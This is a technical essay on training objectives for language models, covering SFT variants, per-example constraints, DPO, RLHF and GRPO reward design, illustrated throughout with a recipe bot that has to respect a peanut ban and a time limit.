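In recipes, the penalty can make another unsafe ingredient more likely. Suppose a peanut-free satay uses sesame paste, and the model gives "peanut" a probability of 0.80, "cashew" 0.10 and "sesame" 0.05 at that point. Training adjusts the raw scores that the model turns into these probabilities. The plain loss pushes the score for "cashew" down by 0.10. Adding unlikelihood with α = 1 for "peanut" pushes it up by 0.30 instead, because some of the probability taken from "peanut" has to go elsewhere. That would be bad for a child who also reacts to tree nuts. *A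 Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) makes the same criticism, that the penalty can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens.

Even when "cashew" is on the list of bad tokens, it rises by 0.20, because the penalty on "peanut" outweighs the one on "cashew". If the developer uses −α log p(S) with both nuts outside S, "cashew" falls, because that term penalizes their combined probability.

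The demonstration still has to supply the replacement answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares unlikelihood training with SFT on prompts that rule out the original answer. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of that answer, while SFT raises the probability of a specified alternative.

Which words to penalize also depends on the context, because a warning to check the soy sauce for peanuts has to use the word. Welleck and colleagues never penalize the token that the demonstrator actually wrote, so "peanut" isn't penalized where it appears in a demonstrated warning. A developer who instead lowered the probability of "peanut" throughout every answer would also teach the bot to stop writing warnings. If the model writes "groundnut" as two tokens, "ground" and "nut", the penalty should fall on "nut" after "ground", since penalizing "ground" would also discourage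 mentions of ground ginger.

Lowering the probability of every token in recipes that broke the ban would also penalize harmless tokens, which make up most of a bad recipe and also occur in good ones. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about flawed reasoning. The penalty on a token also grows without limit as the model becomes more certain of it. A comma with a probability of 0.99 would add 4.6 nats to the loss, more than six times as much as a "peanut" with a probability of 0.5.

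### A limit for every request

Even with weights and penalties, the loss is still an average over all the demonstrations. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 requests for peanut-free food and requires the average probability of peanut to stay below 2%. The model could give peanut a probability of 0.2% on 98 of the requests and 80% on the other two, which ask for satay. The average is about 1.8%, so the model meets the requirement even though it will usually include peanut when answering the two satay requests.

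In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in general that a share s of the cases can exceed a level t whenever s × t is below the limit on the average. They study fine-tuning that damages a model's safety, and aim to limit the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a set amount. Each example either counts toward that share or doesn't, so training can't adjust the count smoothly. They therefore replace it with a ramp that grows with the size of the rise.

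Their main settings allow 5% of the examples to rise by more than 0.1. With the slope they chose for the ramp, the constraint simplifies to an average rise of at most 0.005, counting every improvement as zero. Improvements on easy examples can no longer offset rises on hard ones, but because the constraint is still on an average, a few examples can get much worse.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit for each example separately. Their problem is to

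minimize the average of ℓ₀, subject to ℓ ≤ ε for every example.

In the noodle example, ℓ₀ could be the SFT loss on all the recipes. The constrained quantity ℓ could be the probability of "peanut" where a peanut-free demonstration names its oil, with ε = 1%.

To solve this, they give each example its own multiplier λ, which works like a price for exceeding the limit. The training loss for one example is

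ℓ₀ + ρ × max(0, ℓ − ε + λ/(2ρ))² − λ²/(4ρ),

where ρ sets the strength of the squared penalty. This is an augmented Lagrangian. When ℓ is over the limit, the pressure to reduce it is λ + 2ρ(ℓ − ε). The program takes a few ordinary training steps, then raises λ for every example still over its limit and lowers it for those within it. The satay's multiplier keeps growing until the model changes, while the one for tomato noodles falls to zero. An average constraint would use one multiplier for both. The squared term is there because the simpler version, with only λ(ℓ − ε), may settle on the wrong solution for a neural network.

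A strict limit on every example can be a problem if some examples are wrong. If a recipe labelled peanut-free in fact uses peanut oil, the model can't both imitate it and obey the limit. Hounie and colleagues therefore loosen each limit to ε + u, where training sets u for each example, and add a penalty of β times the average of u². Loosening one example's limit by 0.4 adds the same penalty as loosening 16 examples' limits by 0.1 each. A very large β restores the strict limits, which suits a peanut ban with carefully checked labels, while a small β makes more sense for a soft constraint such as cost.

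The experiments covered three tasks. In the safety task, a model had to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In the function-calling task, it had to choose between calling a tool (another program), answering directly, asking the user a question, and saying that it lacked the right tool. In the length task, a model had to rank search results to favour shorter passages without losing relevance. The table gives the average constraint loss among the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

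| Task | Fixed penalty | Limit on the average | Limit on every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Function calling | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Ranking passages | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |

In the ranking task, a tighter average limit or a larger fixed penalty barely reduced the worst violations. The model did even better on the easy examples but barely improved on the hard ones.

The safety model refused every harmful test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary requests fell by 5%, compared with 9% for the alternatives at the same refusal rate. In function calling, the average limit made the model better at saying it lacked a tool but worse at asking questions, while separate limits improved both more evenly. The difference matters for a recipe bot that should ask about tree nuts before suggesting almond butter. In the ranking task, a length-weighted score fell from 203 to 183 with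 almost no loss of relevance.

The safety result may not carry over to recipes. Training can give most of the probability to a refusal, because it is a standard kind of answer, but there are countless good recipes to spread the probability across. Model A gives the entire demonstrated noodle recipe a probability of about four in ten billion, so a developer could not require that probability to exceed 90%. The developer has to set limits on particular words instead, which again requires a list of what counts as peanut. The limits also apply only to the training requests. Hounie and colleagues found similar patterns on test requests but leave a guarantee for new requests to later work.

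### Imitation as reinforcement learning with a hidden reward

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from a different complaint about the plain loss. In RL, the model writes an answer y, and the basic update is the reward times the gradient of log π(y | x), the direction that makes the answer more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstrated answer y* word for word and 0 for anything else. The model writes y* with probability π(y* | x), so the average update is

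π(y* | x) × the gradient of log π(y* | x).

SFT has the same gradient as RL with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration y*, but without the factor π(y* | x), the model's probability of writing y*. SFT is therefore equivalent to RL with a reward of 1/π(y* | x) for an exact copy. If the model would write the demonstrated recipe one time in a billion, the implicit reward is a billion. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit the examples it was least likely to write.

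Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the missing probability. Doing this for whole answers had almost no effect, because those probabilities are tiny, so they do it token by token:

loss = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability of the demonstrated token and training treats the first pₜ as a fixed number.

The argument about huge rewards is weaker than it sounds, because SFT trains on the demonstrated answer whether or not the model would have sampled it. The huge reward and the tiny chance of earning it therefore cancel out. Under the plain loss, the push on a demonstrated token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the push never exceeds 1. DFT changes it to p(1 − p).

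The results are a better reason to take DFT seriously. After training on 100,000 maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% on five maths benchmarks with DFT and 18.0% with SFT, up from 15.9% before training. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2% with DFT and 23.6% with SFT. On programming tasks in several languages, a third model scored 62.3% with DFT and 57.6% with SFT.

Some of the gain in maths may come from sharper predictions. The DFT update maximizes p instead of log p, which is best done by putting all the probability on the most common demonstrated token. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT moves towards this limit as training continues. The effect resembles lowering the temperature. Wu and colleagues ran their maths tests at a temperature of 1, where an SFT model still sometimes picks less likely tokens, so comparing DFT with an SFT model sampled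 at a lower temperature would help test this explanation. If most of the cooks make the same mistake, DFT would make it more frequent, as a low temperature would.

DFT and focal loss make opposite choices about which tokens to emphasize, as Wu and colleagues note. The table shows the factor by which each multiplies the plain loss on a demonstrated token, with γ = 2 for focal loss:

| Model's probability for the token | Focal loss | DFT |
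|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Which is better depends on why the token was unlikely. If a cook wrote "julienne" where most write "slice", little is lost if the model doesn't learn that choice. But suppose only 1% of satay requests ban peanuts, and a model that ignores the ban gives "sunflower" a probability of 0.01. Under DFT, the few demonstrations that could correct this count for a hundredth of their usual weight, so the models that most need to learn the constraint would learn it most slowly.

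Wu and colleagues found a related weakness on factual questions, where SFT raised a model's accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They also warn against using DFT for hard examples and rare subjects. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared such losses on 27 benchmarks in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They found that giving less weight to unlikely tokens helps when the model is already strong in the subject, that the plain loss works better when the model is weak, and that neither is consistently better in between.

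Later methods try to keep the benefits of DFT while limiting its side effects. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives DFT a firmer theoretical basis, shows that the model drifts steadily away from its starting point, and adds a penalty for that drift. *PriFT* (2026) describes other variants whose weights also depend on how uncertain the model is about the next token. These weights still come from the model's own predictions, which contain no information about each person's allergies.

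### Which loss for the noodles

It makes sense to start with the plain loss on varied demonstrations, then choose changes based on the mistakes that remain. If the bot leaves out ingredients or garbles quantities, combining Dice and topological losses is easy to try. If it writes "peanut" where a peanut-free recipe should name another ingredient, extra weight on −log p(S) at those points addresses the mistake directly. Separate limits are worth the extra work when the average looks good but a few dishes, such as satay, keep failing.

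DFT is better suited to teaching a model to meet the time limit, provided the model can already add up minutes. The demonstrations would contain worked schedules, and the model would gain little from copying each cook's rarer phrases. DFT is a poor way to teach a model that satay sauce contains peanuts.

None of these losses solves the problem that DAgger addresses. If the bot starts its noodle recipe with a 15-minute marinade that no cook used, the demonstrations don't show how to finish in time, no matter how the developer weights their tokens.

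Welleck and colleagues go further in one version, where the model writes its own continuations, a rule marks the words in repeated phrases, and training makes those words less likely. A peanut checker could similarly mark "peanut butter" in the bot's own recipes. But a recipe that takes 25 minutes may have no wrong word in it, so the developer needs a way to judge the whole answer.

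## Learning from comparisons between answers

One way to judge whole answers is to compare them, for example by marking an 18-minute noodle recipe as better than a 25-minute one. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison also includes a bad answer. A preference pair whose worse recipe uses peanut oil can therefore distinguish model A from the harmless "sesame or sunflower" model, which has the same SFT loss, because model A gives the peanut-oil recipe far more probability.

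### From comparisons to a reward

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After SFT, the developer collects comparisons, trains a reward model to predict them, and then trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons efficiently by asking raters to rank four to nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Their reward model was a fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that produces one number for the whole answer instead of probabilities for the next token. The reward model had six billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion.

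Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score. If sesame noodles score 2 points more than peanut noodles, the formula predicts that raters will prefer them 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) over the pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 points to the score of every recipe for the same request doesn't change the predictions.

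In the last step, the policy writes recipes, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π_ref, usually the model after SFT. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own answers, and β sets the penalty's strength. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

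This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a bot puts peanuts in 80% of its satays despite a request not to, and every safe satay scores half a point more than every satay with peanuts. With β = 0.1, the best policy puts peanuts in 2.6% of them. With β = 0.5, it still does so in 60%. Unlike a filter that discards every failing recipe, a finite reward never brings the rate to zero.

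### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to skip the reward model. They rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels out. Let Δ be the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. The loss for a pair is then

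−log σ(β × (Δ_better − Δ_worse)).

This is the DPO loss, which a developer can minimize on a fixed set of pairs, much as in SFT. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new answers from the policy during training, but it needs the starting policy's probabilities for comparison. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to six billion parameters. They found that models trained with it controlled sentiment, summarized and held a dialogue at least as well as models trained with PPO, the usual RL algorithm for RLHF.

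### When the safe recipe becomes less likely too

DPO's weak point is that its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose β = 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of a safe recipe by 2 and that of a peanut recipe by 10. The loss falls from 0.693, its value when both changes are zero, to −log σ(0.8) = 0.371, even though the safe recipe is now about one-seventh as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the safe recipe's log-probability had risen by 4 and the peanut recipe's had fallen by 4.

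Training doesn't stop there either. The strength of the update is proportional to σ(−β × (Δ_better − Δ_worse)), which has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.31. The update still has 62% of its initial strength, even though the peanut recipe is now 22,000 times less likely.

The lost probability has to go to recipes outside the pair. Some may be sesame satays with slightly different wording, which would be harmless, but others may contain groundnut oil.

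This fall is common in practice, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test pairs as well as training pairs. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why the loss permits it. They prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty for drifting covers every possible answer or only those in the pairs. In the second case, the best policy cuts the probability of every answer in the pairs to at most 37% of its starting value, as long as some answer outside the pairs has at least as high a reward.

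Where the probability goes matters more to the parent. Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied this in a very simple setting in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). A model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement, and each run trained it with DPO on one statement and one pair of words. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten runs with different statements.

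| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | None of note |

In the last row, the probability went mostly to variants such as "yes", so the fall did no harm. In the other rows, the two words had similar meanings, and training the model to prefer one made an opposite or unrelated answer more likely.

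This can happen because training does not adjust each word's score separately. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers and the text so far by another, and it scores a word by how well the two lists match. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the representation of the text in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, so other words that point in the same direction, such as "Yes", can gain probability. If the scores were adjusted separately, DPO would raise the score of "No", lower that of "Never" by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so "No" would always gain probability.

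The same researchers found a more serious case when they trained models to refuse harmful requests. They generated two answers to each request and marked refusals as better than harmful answers. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and another model chose between them. After DPO, the share of training requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The training didn't reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

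Someone training a recipe model could make a similar mistake by asking people which of two peanut-free satays tastes better. Both recipes comply with the peanut ban, as both refusals did, and training on the comparison could shift probability from peanut-free satays to ones with peanuts. The effect may be smaller because recipes vary much more than refusals, but developers can easily test for it by measuring how often the model violates the ban before and after training.

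Satay is a particular worry because of the squeezing effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO can shift probability from almost every answer to the one that was already most likely, excluding the rejected answer. If 80% of a model's satays contain peanut, making one peanut satay less likely could make another more likely.

### Remedies

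The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, which separately penalizes a fall in the safe recipe's probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies DPO with such a term. The preferred answers' implicit reward (β × Δ) stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while the rejected answers' implicit reward fell to −14.2. The study didn't test whether the preferred answers would have fallen without the term. The model still got worse at some tasks it wasn't trained on.

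A developer can also prevent the drop in refusals by removing the pairs that cause it. Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop. Adding the SFT term to the full set also prevented it, but training on the filtered data raised the refusal rate more.

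Pipano and colleagues change the loss instead. Their SquaredPO loss replaces β with β divided by π/π_ref, so β grows as an answer becomes less likely. In the example above, the fall of 2 in the safe recipe's log-probability reduces the margin between the recipes by 1.48 instead of 0.2. A fall of 3 in the peanut recipe's log-probability increases the margin by 6, which almost eliminates the loss. Training therefore pushes neither recipe's probability much further.

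It's unclear whether the new losses lead to better answers. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, five times with each of 20 versions of DPO. After correction for the number of comparisons, no version did significantly better than the original, and one, SimPO, did much worse. The versions included Cal-DPO, which aims to stop preferred answers from becoming less likely. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that four alternatives did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews. But neither study measured constraint violations, and a loss could keep safe satays likely without improving a model's arithmetic. I would expect better pairs and an SFT term to help the recipe bot more than a new loss would.

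### What raters miss

Comparisons are limited by what raters know. Suppose raters choose between two satay recipes for someone with a peanut allergy, one safe and the other tastier but made with groundnut oil. They notice the oil in 30% of cases and then always choose the safe recipe, but they choose it only 20% of the time when they miss the oil. Overall, they prefer the safe recipe in 44% of comparisons, so a reward model that accurately predicts their choices gives the unsafe recipe a higher score, and RL then makes the language model more likely to produce it. The safe recipe would score higher only if raters noticed the oil more than 37.5% of the time.

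Raters also often disagree with each other. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, they agreed 72.6% of the time. The researchers point out that the raters hadn't written the requests, so they may have misread what the users wanted. For example, a rater without allergies may take "no peanuts" as a matter of taste when the user is allergic.

A learned reward can treat a ban on peanuts as a soft constraint even if raters notice every peanut. Suppose they choose the peanut-free recipe 95% of the time when two recipes are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the penalty for peanuts is then 2.9 points, so a peanut satay that earns 4 points more for taste, cost and clarity still gets the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues had raters record whether an answer met the stated constraints separately from its overall quality when evaluating their finished models. The developer of a recipe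 model could separate the two judgments during training too.

Finally, informative pairs can be rare. Suppose 1% of requests ban peanuts, and the model includes them in 10% of its answers to those requests. If the developer samples two answers to each of 10,000 requests, only about 18 pairs will contain one recipe that follows the ban and one that breaks it, and the other pairs will mostly teach the model about taste.

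How often each kind of pair appears in the data can change what DPO learns. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows this with three possible answers, worth 1, 2 and 0 points, and a policy too simple to represent every set of probabilities for them. When the data compared each two answers equally often, DPO raised the average reward from 1 to 1.17. With a different balance of comparisons, it made the best answer the least likely and lowered the average to 0.895. A small recipe model that can't fit every pair might likewise fail to fit the few about peanuts.

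### Building pairs with a checker

A developer with a checker doesn't have to wait for informative pairs to turn up. One way to build them is as follows:

1. Write a request with a constraint, such as satay noodles without peanuts.
2. Sample recipes until one passes every check.
3. Have a model rewrite it so that it breaks only that constraint, for example by replacing the sunflower seed butter with peanut butter.
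4. Run all the checks again, and keep the pair only if the peanut check is the only result that changed.
5. Mark the original as better.

To break the time limit, the rewritten recipe could simmer the sauce for 12 minutes longer. The two versions should otherwise be equally tasty, cheap and well written, so the model can't learn to prefer one for another reason. It also helps to include the model's own recipes that failed a check, because these contain the mistakes it actually makes. The checker's mistakes still carry over into the pairs.

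*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) takes a related approach outside cooking. It keeps the ordinary DPO loss and changes only the selection and proportions of matched pairs used in training.

Pairs of recipes that differ in one ingredient don't necessarily cause the fall in probability described above just because their wording is similar. When Razin and colleagues sorted ordinary chat pairs by how many edits separate the two answers, closeness in wording didn't predict the fall. Similarity in the model's internal representations did, along with a tendency for the rejected answer to be longer. So the developer should keep the two recipes about the same length and measure whether the safe ones become less likely during training.

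Another problem is that DPO may change how the model writes steps that both recipes share. Up to the first difference, the recipes have the same words in the same context, so the probabilities of those words cancel out of the loss. After it, identical steps follow different text, so their probabilities no longer cancel. *TD-DPO* (2026), which trains a model for conversations with autistic children, found that DPO shifted predictions for shared words more than a variant that concentrates on the differences did. The DPO model also gave less probability to ending its answer, which made it prone to repetitive loops.

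The developer should also include some reversed pairs, in which the peanut recipe is the better answer to a request that doesn't ban peanuts. However, Razin and colleagues show that a preferred answer loses more probability when it is also the rejected answer to another request. Writing new recipes for the reversed pairs reduces this effect, and adding the SFT loss helps keep the safe recipe from losing probability.

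### Why it can help to learn to judge first

DPO was meant to make the separate reward model unnecessary, but developers of leading models have often kept one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why keeping one works better, since a reward model trained on a set of pairs can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. The recipes that the policy writes during RL don't add any human judgments either.

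Under ideal conditions, RLHF gains nothing over DPO by training a separate reward model. The two methods provably end up with the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions and training finds the best solution each time.

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using pairs of summaries that people had compared. One version learned from these pairs by ordinary DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair for DPO. In this online version, the policy learns from scores on its own answers, which is the essential feature of RLHF, but the training algorithm and settings are the same as in the ordinary version. GPT-4o, acting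 as judge, preferred the online version's summaries more often. The gap in win rate was 10 to 12 points and stayed about the same when the researchers varied the amount of data. A round of online training also improved a model that had already gone through ordinary DPO, without any new human judgments.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the advantage of online training. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely helped, so more examples alone probably don't explain it. The online round still helped when all the original pairs came from the SFT model and were labelled by GPT-4o, so the benefit doesn't depend on a wide variety of human data.

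They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy that produces one has to know which way to turn at every point. A reward model can learn the simple rule from relatively few pairs, and RL then searches only among policies that do well by a simple rule. DPO has to find the right policy directly from the pairs, among many more candidates.

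Some of their results support this. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Reward models that had to compute their score from the probabilities of individual tokens, as DPO implicitly does, were also worse at predicting people's choices on new pairs.

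The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear in some cases, and they tested two. With summaries of only two words, producing a good answer is hardly more complex than judging one, and online training added at most about one percentage point. In the second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Judging a summary this way requires the reference for its post, and a model that had learned the references could just copy them. Online training brought no improvement, but another round of ordinary DPO still helped a little, so the model hadn't reached its limit.

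These tests make the explanation plausible but don't settle it. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. The theory also predicts that the gap would close with unlimited pairs, because they would eventually show the policy what to do in every situation, but the gap did not narrow in the experiments. The researchers respond that summarization would need far more data than they had.

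For the noodles, the time limit shows the clearest difference between judging a recipe and writing one. A judge can work out how long a finished recipe takes and compare that with 20 minutes, but the model has to anticipate the schedule from the first ingredient it writes. The peanut ban is similar when the dish is a satay. The same list of peanut ingredients works for judging every dish, but the replacement that makes a good sauce depends on the dish.

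The gap would be small if a parent asked only for the name of a peanut-free oil, or if the developer scored recipes by their overlap with one cook's version. Comparisons also don't help when the relevant fact is missing. If neither the raters nor the model has the information that a certain stir-fry sauce contains peanut, the reward model can't correct the policy when it recommends that sauce.

Swamy and colleagues had to learn their judge from comparisons because no one can write down exactly what makes a summary good. For rules about peanuts and cooking times, the developer has already written much of the judge as checkers, and can use the checkers' results as a reward instead of learning those rules from raters' comparisons.

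## Writing a reward and training on it

When checkers supply the reward, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model trains on recipes it generates, so the developer needs requests and checkers but no good recipes to imitate. Someone still has to decide how to combine the check results into a single reward, and a careless formula can teach the model to include peanuts even when the request rules them out.

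### Adding, multiplying or setting a limit

The most obvious formula is a weighted sum. Suppose a recipe earns 0.4 for containing no peanut, 0.3 for being ready within 20 minutes and up to 0.3 for taste. A tasty peanut satay that takes 18 minutes scores 0.60. A peanut-free satay that takes 25 minutes and tastes average scores 0.55, so training would favour the dish that could harm the child.

Giving the peanut check more than half of the total weight would rank every safe dish above every dish with peanuts. The developer could also multiply by the check, which makes a gated reward:

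reward = a × (t + q) / 2.

Here a is 1 for a peanut-free recipe and 0 otherwise, t is 1 for a recipe that meets the time limit and 0 otherwise, and q is a taste score from 0 to 1. The peanut satay now scores 0, and the peanut-free recipe that misses the time limit scores 0.25. A peanut-free recipe that misses the time limit and has a taste score of 0 also scores 0, so the developer may prefer to give recipes with peanuts −1.

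Even a gated reward doesn't make the ban absolute, because RL maximizes the average reward. Suppose the bot could write satay recipes in two styles. The cautious style always produces a peanut-free dish that is ready on time and has a taste score of 0.5, for a reward of 0.75. The bold style produces dishes that are ready on time and have a perfect taste score, but 10% of them contain peanut, so its average reward is 0.90. Training would favour the bold style. It would do so even if recipes with peanut scored −1, because the bold style would still average 0.80.

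A Lagrangian method starts from the violation rate that the developer will accept. The goal is to

maximize average quality, subject to v ≤ ε,

where quality is (t + q)/2, v is the violation rate and ε is the limit. Each recipe earns its quality, minus a penalty λ if it contains peanut. After each round of training, the program measures v and changes the penalty:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(v − ε)),

where η sets how fast it moves. This resembles the separate multipliers for each example described earlier, but here λ applies to whole answers that the model wrote itself.

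The bold style earns 1 − 0.1λ on average, so the cautious style is better once λ exceeds 2.5. If the limit is 1%, λ starts at 1 and η is 5, each round of bold recipes adds 0.45 to λ. After four rounds λ reaches 2.8, so the developer doesn't have to guess in advance that the penalty should be about 2.5.

But the cautious style has no violations, so the penalty λ falls by 0.05 a round, and after seven rounds the bold style is better again. Over many rounds, the violation rate averages about 1%, but a developer who saves the model at the wrong moment gets one that includes peanut 10% of the time. Real policies change more gradually, though λ can still swing. Setting the limit to zero prevents λ from falling but makes the food duller. Because the limit applies to an average, requests for satay may need their own penalty.

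### How GRPO uses the reward

Many recent studies of constraints use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in 2024 for maths problems. For each request, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers.
2. The checkers give each answer a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
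4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the bot writes four satays in response to a request for a peanut-free one in 20 minutes. The table compares the weighted sum with the gated reward:

| Recipe | Weighted reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanuts, on time, tasty | 0.60 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.26 |
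| Safe, late, middling | 0.55 | −1.09 | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| Safe, on time, middling | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Safe, on time, tasty | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.26 |

The gated rewards average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.395, so the peanut satay's advantage is −0.5/0.395, or −1.26. With the weighted sum, training discourages the late dish more than the peanut satay. If the other three recipes had all been safe, late and middling, the weighted sum would have given the satay the highest reward in the group and an advantage of 1.73, and training would have made it more likely.

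Every token in a recipe gets the same advantage, so when a peanut satay recipe fails, "chop the carrots" becomes less likely along with "peanut butter". But good recipes also contain "chop the carrots", so over many groups the effects on shared wording largely cancel out. "Peanut butter" appears only in recipes that fail, so its probability keeps falling. The developer doesn't have to mark the dangerous word, which they would have to do with a weighted imitation loss.

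GRPO limits how much one group can change the model by comparing each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the recipe. Once the probability has moved by a set proportion in the intended direction, often 20%, that token adds nothing more to the update. Developers can also penalize the model for drifting from the starting policy, as in RLHF.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happens whether all four satays contain peanuts or all four are perfect. Suppose the reward is pass or fail and the model writes 16 recipes for each request. If 20% of its recipes pass, 97% of the groups contain both passes and failures. If 1% or 99% pass, only 15% of the groups do. At a pass rate of 99.9%, only 1.6% of the groups are mixed, so most of GRPO's computation goes to groups without a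 violation just when the remaining violations matter most. A lone failure among 16 recipes gets a large advantage, −3.87, which partly compensates for how rare such groups are.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards how far apart the rewards were. Rewards of 0.70, 0.725, 0.775 and 0.80 produce the same four advantages as 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. When every recipe is safe and within the time limit, small errors in the taste score can affect training as strongly as the presence of peanuts would.

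It also limits what a large penalty can do. If the peanut satay in the table scored −100 instead of 0, its advantage would fall only from −1.26 to −1.73. The three safe recipes would get advantages of 0.57, 0.58 and 0.58, so the model would learn almost nothing from that group about cooking on time. A Lagrangian penalty that keeps growing soon stops discouraging peanuts any more strongly and starts to weaken the training signal for everything else.

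### When almost every recipe fails

If the bot never writes a passing recipe for a hard request, a pass-or-fail reward can't get training started. Often, though, the bot can write one but rarely does. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval request instead of one. The share of requests with at least one complying answer rose by more than 20%, which gave RL complying answers to reinforce.

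One remedy is to start with simpler requests and build up to the full one. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, turned each request with five constraints into five requests, the first with one constraint and the last with all of them. If a bot has an independent 50% chance of meeting each constraint, only 3% of its recipes meet all five, and 60% of groups of 16 recipes contain no success. With one constraint, almost every group contains both successes and failures. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 71.7 on IFEval when trained with the simpler requests and 67.7 when trained without them.

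The developer can also use the share of constraints met as the reward. This lets the model learn from partial success, but it can hide which constraint was missed. A peanut-free satay that takes 25 minutes and a peanut satay that takes 18 each meet one of two constraints, so both earn 0.5. If a GRPO group contained only these two, the model would learn nothing from it because the rewards are equal.

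*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the all-or-nothing reward but relabels some failures. It removes from the request any constraints that an answer broke, then treats the answer as a success. The slow satay becomes a good answer to "satay noodles, no peanuts", and the peanut satay becomes a good answer to "satay noodles in 20 minutes". Both answers also stay in the training data as failures at the original request. The data therefore shows the same peanut satay succeeding without the peanut ban and failing with it, much as a pair of demonstrations that differ only in the constraint would.

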